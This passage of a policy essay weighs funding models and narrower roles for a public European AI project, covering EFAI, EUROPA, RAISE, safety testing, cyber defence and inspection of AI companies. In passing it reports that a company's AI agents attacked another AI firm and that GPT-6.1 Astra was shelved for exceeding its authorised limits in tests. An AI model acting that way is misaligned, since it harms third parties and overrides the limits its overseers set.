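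In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder when companies can hide their progress, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that more knowledge of capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other. A project that competes for years is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

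Anthropic's conduct supports the argument that the project would race ahead. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (itbb) reports that the company removed its commitment to pause from its safety policy on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar limits, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports. It also warns that its models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a Wharton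 professor who says the company is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

Companies have legal reasons to disclose every danger, so their spending is better evidence of their priorities than their warnings are. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety in a sample week in July. They also report that the company called a continuous, overlapping series of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

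Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The industry has not agreed on a common pace. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord in September, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster.

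None of this shows that free models caused the racing. Anthropic still has high margins and more demand than it can serve, and the competitors Kaplan had in mind were presumably the other frontier companies.

OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence against the argument, because it paused training and withheld a product during a price war. In July it cut the price of one of its leading models by 80%, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Axios reported in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Reuters reported in September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

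But OpenAI's pause came after its own agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, so a public scandal had already made caution urgent. A two-week pause also sacrificed little of its lead. On a 4.4-month lead, it would reduce the advantage in task length from 1.74 to about 1.64 times. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra during the pause, and by the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, Mowshowitz was already waiting for version 6.2. Few customers would want an assistant that exceeds its instructions, so holding it back also made commercial sense. A joint project that released one model a year would have nothing comparable to sell while it waited.

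### Which kinds of funding pass the pressure on?

The financial harm from a pause depends on who pays the fixed costs. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's income varies with use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could raise the risk of default. At the European laboratory's budget, a four-month pause would still cost €3.3–3.9 billion. The project would have to cover all of that itself if it relied on sales alone, but only €0.8–1 billion if governments paid three quarters of the development cost.

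| Source of money | How the pressure reaches the project | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Members threaten to leave | Commitments that last several years |
| Share sales in stages | Buyers judge the lead before each sale | Raising money for several training runs at once |
| Loans | Repayments fall due during a pause | Governments agree to cover repayments |
| Sales to customers | Income drops as soon as the lead ends | A cash reserve |
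| Guaranteed purchases | Buyers demand the newest model, or don't renew | Long contracts that reward testing |
| Pledges of computing power | Companies take their chips back | Pledges for a fixed term |

Assessed contributions protect best against commercial pressure, though they do nothing about governments that want to race for military or strategic reasons. Loans are probably the worst option. Aghion and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their work that companies may innovate more under pressure from debt, especially where competition is weak. That might be welcome in a car maker, but a laboratory that has to meet a repayment could cut its safety tests to do so. The European plan would face this risk if the EU borrowed the money for it.

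Guaranteed purchases could ease the pressure on Tan and colleagues' Public AI Company, but the threat of a planned shutdown if it fails to scale would bring the pressure back. The pledges of computing power that Brundage proposes would mostly avoid it, as long as companies couldn't withdraw their chips for their own models. Limits on publishing weights could also ease the pressure, as could openness by the project itself. In Gan's model, the incentive to race disappears if every company publishes its findings immediately, though some of it returns if they publish late.

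Forethought's design only partly protects the project from pressure to race. Its voting rules would stop an impatient investor from forcing a release, and members would agree on a responsible scaling policy by supermajority. But the project would need to impress buyers each time it sold new shares, even when it might want to pause.

Voting control may do little to relieve the pressure to race. Anthropic's founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, according to Mowshowitz, so outside shareholders can't outvote them on most matters. The company still releases models continuously because it needs the income to pay for the next one.

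## Could the project accept a narrower role?

A joint project can avoid competing with free models if it stops selling general-purpose ones. It could do research that investors won't fund, study and test the safety of other developers' models, make restricted tools for member governments, or supply models for public services. Most of this work would cost about a tenth of the €10–11.7 billion a year that the "CERN for AI" planners budgeted, but the project would give up any chance of slowing the AI race by leading it. Europe has already begun two projects of roughly this kind.

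### Research too far from a product

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), presents it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports that the non-profit laboratory will take on work that needs more resources than a university team has and whose commercial uses are too distant for many investors.

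The laboratory's planned research includes new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific research and models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action. Super Express, a Polish newspaper, describes the aim as technology that goes beyond today's large language models. Current free language models are poor substitutes for most of this, and the laboratory doesn't need customers to survive.

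The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Companies have committed €800 million over five years, but part of that is computing time and engineering help, and Libnanews notes that the announcement doesn't specify how much cash the laboratory will receive. The founding partners include the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of Lidl's German parent group. Super Express attributes the whole €800 million to those two companies. If that is right, losing either one would seriously damage the project's funding.

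AMD can gain from taking part even if the laboratory never sells anything, because researchers who develop new methods on AMD's chips make those chips more attractive to other buyers. AMD supplies the processors for LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million public supercomputer expected to start work in Finland in the second half of 2027 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*).

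The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running day and night, while the "CERN for AI" plan has 400,000, or 35 times as many. At that plan's 2024 prices, a GPU costs about 93 cents an hour over a four-year life, so the governments' contribution would be worth roughly €93 million a year. With €160 million a year from companies, EFAI would have about €250 million a year, or 2–3% of the "CERN for AI" budget.

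What could it train with that? Suppose the laboratory spent a whole year's allowance on one model, using chips that can do 10^15 operations a second and manage a third of that in practice:

10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 1/3 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is several times the estimated computation behind GPT-4, and about an eighth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. Newer chips would provide more. But the run would leave the laboratory no computing time for other research that year, and it would be possible only if enough of the chips were in one place. The founders haven't announced which sites will provide the hours. Time spread across machines in several countries suits many small experiments but not one large training run.

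The legal structure separates the computing from the research. The governments are forming a consortium to hold the shared computing capacity, and the consortium will own the laboratory. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders and first research topics, and operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

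EFAI gives up most of the income from its discoveries. It plans to practise open science and to start companies when a result becomes usable, but the founders haven't yet chosen licences for its results or model weights. If it publishes a better way to train models, the companies with the most chips will probably benefit first. If it reserves the method for its spin-offs, their investors will take much of the profit.

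The EU has a cheaper version of the same role in RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science. It received €107 million from the EU's research budget, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*, and works as a network of existing institutions. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Sanofi and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are among those that have pledged support, which can be models, computing, data or money. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that Mistral and CERN will build a large physics model together. Few customers would pay for a physics model, so a free rival would take little revenue from it.

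### Did free models push Europe off the frontier?

EFAI is probably an earlier plan, the European *Frontier* AI Initiative, under a more modest name. This is an inference from their overlap. They share initials, both are public-private non-profits, and both expect private investors to take over work that succeeds. France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch the earlier plan in the first quarter of 2026. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), welcomed that plan's aim to "develop models that push the frontiers of AI".

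If so, the name change looks like a retreat, but there is little sign that free models caused it. Neither Libnanews nor Super Express mentions them as a reason. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, told Super Express that the next breakthroughs must be made in Europe as well as used there. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the project's purpose as reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers, which would be a reason to build a frontier model.

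Cost is a better explanation. CFG estimated that the cost of frontier models was growing 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold growth that Epoch AI estimates for training runs. It also warned that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train such models. At CFG's rate, the cost more than doubled between the planned launch and the actual one. EFAI's €250 million a year was too small from the start.

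The retreat may also be smaller than it appears from the names. The earlier plan already emphasised risky research and new approaches that profit-seeking companies neglect, and Telecompaper still describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models. "Frontier" can mean the best models on sale or research that nobody has done before, and EFAI has given up only the first aim.

### Models for public services

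On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge competition, as Pala (2026) reports in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*. The consortium plans to build and give away an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages. It is led by Domyn, an Italian company that specialises in models that run on the customer's own machines, and its partners include the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

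EUROPA's prize is the use of up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*. Domyn also has a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026). If it ran all year, that cluster alone would supply about 50 million chip-hours, half the annual amount that governments are considering for EFAI.

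Public models of this kind are cheap by frontier standards. An earlier European project, OpenEuroLLM, had a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe programme, according to Slator's *OpenEuroLLM, an ‘Open, Compliant, Diverse’ Series of Foundation Models*. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Pala describes 400 billion parameters as a scale associated with the world's most advanced systems, but the largest open models now have about two trillion. Although EUROPA will probably be weaker than those models at general work, its smaller size is an advantage for a hospital group or a city council. At one byte per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model fits in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, while a two-trillion-parameter model needs at least four such servers.

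The best argument for publicly funding EUROPA is that it could serve languages with small markets. AI Central argues that private investors favour languages with large markets, so companies put off the others. A Lithuanian ministry doesn't need the world's best model for programming, but it does need one that writes correct Lithuanian. EUROPA will be worth its cost for this purpose if it writes better Lithuanian than a Chinese model that the ministry has adapted with its own documents.

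The Commission didn't narrow EUROPA in response to open models either. When it opened the competition in February, it asked for more than 400 billion parameters. Clubic suggests that American restrictions hastened the award, which came a week after the order that took Fable 5 offline. But the competition was already four months old by then, so the order came too late to shape it.

EUROPA gives up licence income, and anyone outside Europe can use the model for free. It also adds to the supply of free models that would undercut a joint project's sales. The Commission also chose only one winner, which AI Central says leaves no fallback if EUROPA fails. A second team that adapted an existing open model to the smaller languages would be an inexpensive precaution.

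### Safety research and testing

An organization can test AI models without building its own, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CFG presents the early UK AI Safety Institute as a partial template for a public AI body that can start work quickly.

Open weights make this work easier. A tester needs a company's permission to look inside a closed model, but can download an open one, examine it, strip out its safeguards and repeat an experiment years later. The project could therefore study models seven to ten months behind the frontier without asking anyone. For the newest closed models it would depend on the companies for access, and early access matters. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults it found in its own tests, before any customer had used the model.

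Some safety research needs large training runs, for example to check that a method that makes a small model honest also works on a large one. Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate the cost roughly. It used about 6% of its research computing for safety in one sample week, and its development computing ran at $11.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $700 million a year. Adding 500 researchers at the European planners' average of €500,000 brings the total to around €950 million a year, counting a dollar as a euro.

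The estimate is based on a single week and on Anthropic's own definition of safety work, but it suggests that a public laboratory could match a leading company's safety spending for less than a tenth of what the "CERN for AI" laboratory would spend. That laboratory would probably trail in general-purpose models. A safety role would most directly serve the mission the Centre for Future Generations gave it, "building AI systems people can trust".

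Governments would have to pay for nearly all of a narrower project. AI companies might buy tests, but a laboratory that depended on their fees would have a reason to please them.

### Restricted tools for member governments

Cyber defence is the most promising restricted product, because free models are weaker at it and Chinese developers had started to scale back their models' cyber capabilities by November. The project could share a tool with member governments without ever putting it on general sale, much as Europe planned a secure Galileo service for governments.

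The project could build it cheaply by adapting an open model. It would train the model further on members' records of past attacks and on their own software, then connect it to programs that check whether a repair works. Defenders have one advantage because they can give the model their complete source code, which an attacker often lacks. But with the lags and doubling time used earlier, an attacker with the newest closed model could still handle tasks more than twice as long.

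To close that gap, the project would need either to pay the full cost of training its own frontier model or to rely on an American model, which Washington could cut off. First-rate cyber defence is therefore the one narrow role that could still require a frontier budget.

Secrecy creates further problems. CFG thinks a public laboratory is the right home for security-sensitive research because the work needs careful oversight, but warns that it would attract spies and thieves. The largest intelligence services would probably keep their best tools to themselves, so the work would mainly benefit smaller members that couldn't build their own. An open-science laboratory such as EFAI would also be poorly suited to this work, which would need separate staff and machines.

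### What the roles cost, and who would stay

The costs below are rough and come from the cases and estimates above.

| Role | Cost | Who pays | What the project gives up | Frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research far from a product | About €250 million a year at EFAI's size | Companies, partly in kind, and governments through computing time | Sales, and much of the profit from discoveries | No |
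| Public-service models | €37 million for OpenEuroLLM; EUROPA's prize is computing time | EU and national budgets, with some company resources | Licence income | No |
| Safety research and testing | About €950 million a year to match one leading company | Governments | Sales, and its own frontier model to study | No, but it needs access to frontier models |
| Cyber defence | Low for an adapted open model; the full frontier budget for the best | Governments | Private customers and openness | Only to match the best attackers |

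Leaving out cyber defence, these roles would cost about €1.2 billion a year. A smaller bill also makes it easier to keep members. Suppose *n* governments pay equal shares of a bill *B*, and each values the project's work at *S*. Assume they can get equally good models for nothing and don't care about contracts or influence. A member that leaves saves *B*/*n*. If the project then shrinks by that member's share, the member loses *S*/*n*. It stays if

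*S* / *n* > *B* / *n*, or simply *S* > *B*

Each member therefore has to value the work for its own sake at more than the project's total cost. The ten invented governments in the earlier free-riding example each valued the project's safety work at €3 billion, so they would leave a project that cost €8 billion a year and stay in one that cost €1.2 billion. But a project that can't hold back the race also provides less safety. If its work were worth less than €1.2 billion to each government, they would leave the cheaper project too.

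### Can a project behind the frontier slow the race?

Forethought wants its project to have a long lead so that it can pause at dangerous moments, and Brundage wants the leading developers to pool their safety research. A laboratory that trains no frontier models can do neither, because it has no lead and many of the best safety researchers will want to work where the newest models are.

How much a project would lose by accepting a narrower role depends on its design. The European laboratory and the Public AI Company would start behind and ask nobody else to stop, so they couldn't slow the race even in a broader role. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, they would be extra competitors, and everyone would be slightly safer if they dropped out. Forethought and Brundage want to merge the existing leaders, so a narrower role would abandon the main purpose of their proposals.

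A narrower project could still help others slow down, first by verifying compliance. In Gan's model, companies accept delay far more readily under a rule that binds them all, but somebody has to check that everyone obeys it. Fudenberg and Koh found that companies struggle to hold back when their rivals can hide progress, and Forethought's draft treaty needs inspectors who can tell whether a model is learning to automate AI research.

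If the project stopped selling products, other companies could more easily trust it with their secrets, so it would be better placed to inspect them. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse inspectors from a laboratory that was trying to take its customers.

Inspectors also need expertise, and they are more likely to notice something wrong if they have trained large models themselves. EFAI's computing time would let its researchers practise training models at several times the scale of GPT-4. But leading companies have moved well beyond GPT-4, and knowledge of training methods goes out of date quickly. The project would probably need to exchange staff with the companies it inspected, which would risk some of its independence.

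Governments could use shared standards straight away. DeepSeek's own results and CAISI's differed by about six months on how far V4 Pro trailed American models, so a ministry choosing a model has to decide which to believe. If European public buyers all required the same tests, developers would have a commercial reason to take them.

All of this depends on powers that the project can't give itself. Inspectors need either a law that compels companies to give them access or an agreement in which companies volunteer it. The EU can set conditions for companies that sell in Europe, but it has much less power over a model that an American or Chinese company keeps for internal use. Without an agreement to slow down, inspectors can only report on the AI race.

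The choice therefore depends on what governments could agree to. If they could bind the leading companies to common limits, a modest and independent inspector would probably do more for safety than another competitor. If they could agree only to build something together, a project with a long lead could stop its own work, a power no inspector has. Under Forethought's design, the project would spend heavily to gain that power and would have to keep its lead to use it.

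EFAI doesn't yet offer much of this. The subjects Libnanews lists don't include testing or verification, although the laboratory's leaders haven't yet chosen its first programmes. Openly published learning methods could even help the leading companies go faster. CFG had urged the earlier initiative to focus on models that people can understand and control, which would have brought it closer to the safety role.

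### Adapt what is free and build what is missing

A project could also combine these roles, buying or adapting cheap models for most purposes and training its own only where the market leaves a gap. Nineteen European countries have joined a similar plan under a scheme that lets EU governments jointly subsidise strategic projects. Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata* reports that the plan, coordinated by Germany, is broader than building a European language model to compete with the big technology companies. It includes open base models, tools for adapting them, and specialised models for sectors such as manufacturing, energy, health and defence.

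The plan still includes a general-purpose model, though. *IPCEI AI Value Chain* (2026), a description by the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, lists a "sovereign foundation model" alongside models for particular industries. A stricter middle course would start from the best open model, wherever it came from.

What should such a project build for itself? Suppose a new capability is worth *b* a month to the members, over and above what free models offer, and costs *C* to build. If free models match it after *L* months, it is worth building when

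*b* × *L* > *C*

Suppose two tools each cost €150 million and are each worth €20 million a month until others match them. A coding assistant that free models match after five months would return €100 million, a loss of €50 million. A tool for searching court records in small languages, which no one else builds for three years, would return €720 million.

Free models soon catch up on hard problems that are lucrative, because developers all over the world work on them. Problems that have few paying customers or depend on public-sector data that is not openly available can stay unsolved for years. The project should therefore build what outsiders have little reason to build, even when the work is technically modest.

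That rule also excludes industries that can pay for their own models, where public money would add little. For example, BMW, Mistral and Siemens agreed to develop AI models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations at the Paris conference where governments launched EFAI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

Much of the computing capacity is already planned. The Commission expects its €10 billion of public funding for AI gigafactories to attract at least €20 billion from private investors, and 18 member states are taking part, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. Big American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres this year. Europe's total looks small for competing at the frontier, but adapting and running open models takes far less computing than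 training frontier ones.

The middle course also removes much of the pressure to rush, because the project would earn no premium for being ahead and so would lose none by testing for an extra month. The project could check each new open model for hidden faults before ministries adopted it, which would be especially useful for Chinese models that some governments distrust. The staff who did the safety research would provide this service to members.

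The weak point of this narrower role is that it depends on a supply of new open models. If Chinese and American developers stopped publishing weights, the project's adapted models would fall further behind the frontier every month. EUROPA makes more sense as insurance against that than as a rival to the best free models. Even a mediocre home-grown base model would give Europe a starting point and a team that knew how to train the next one. The protection would last only if the Commission kept paying for new versions, but EUROPA's computing prize runs for one year.
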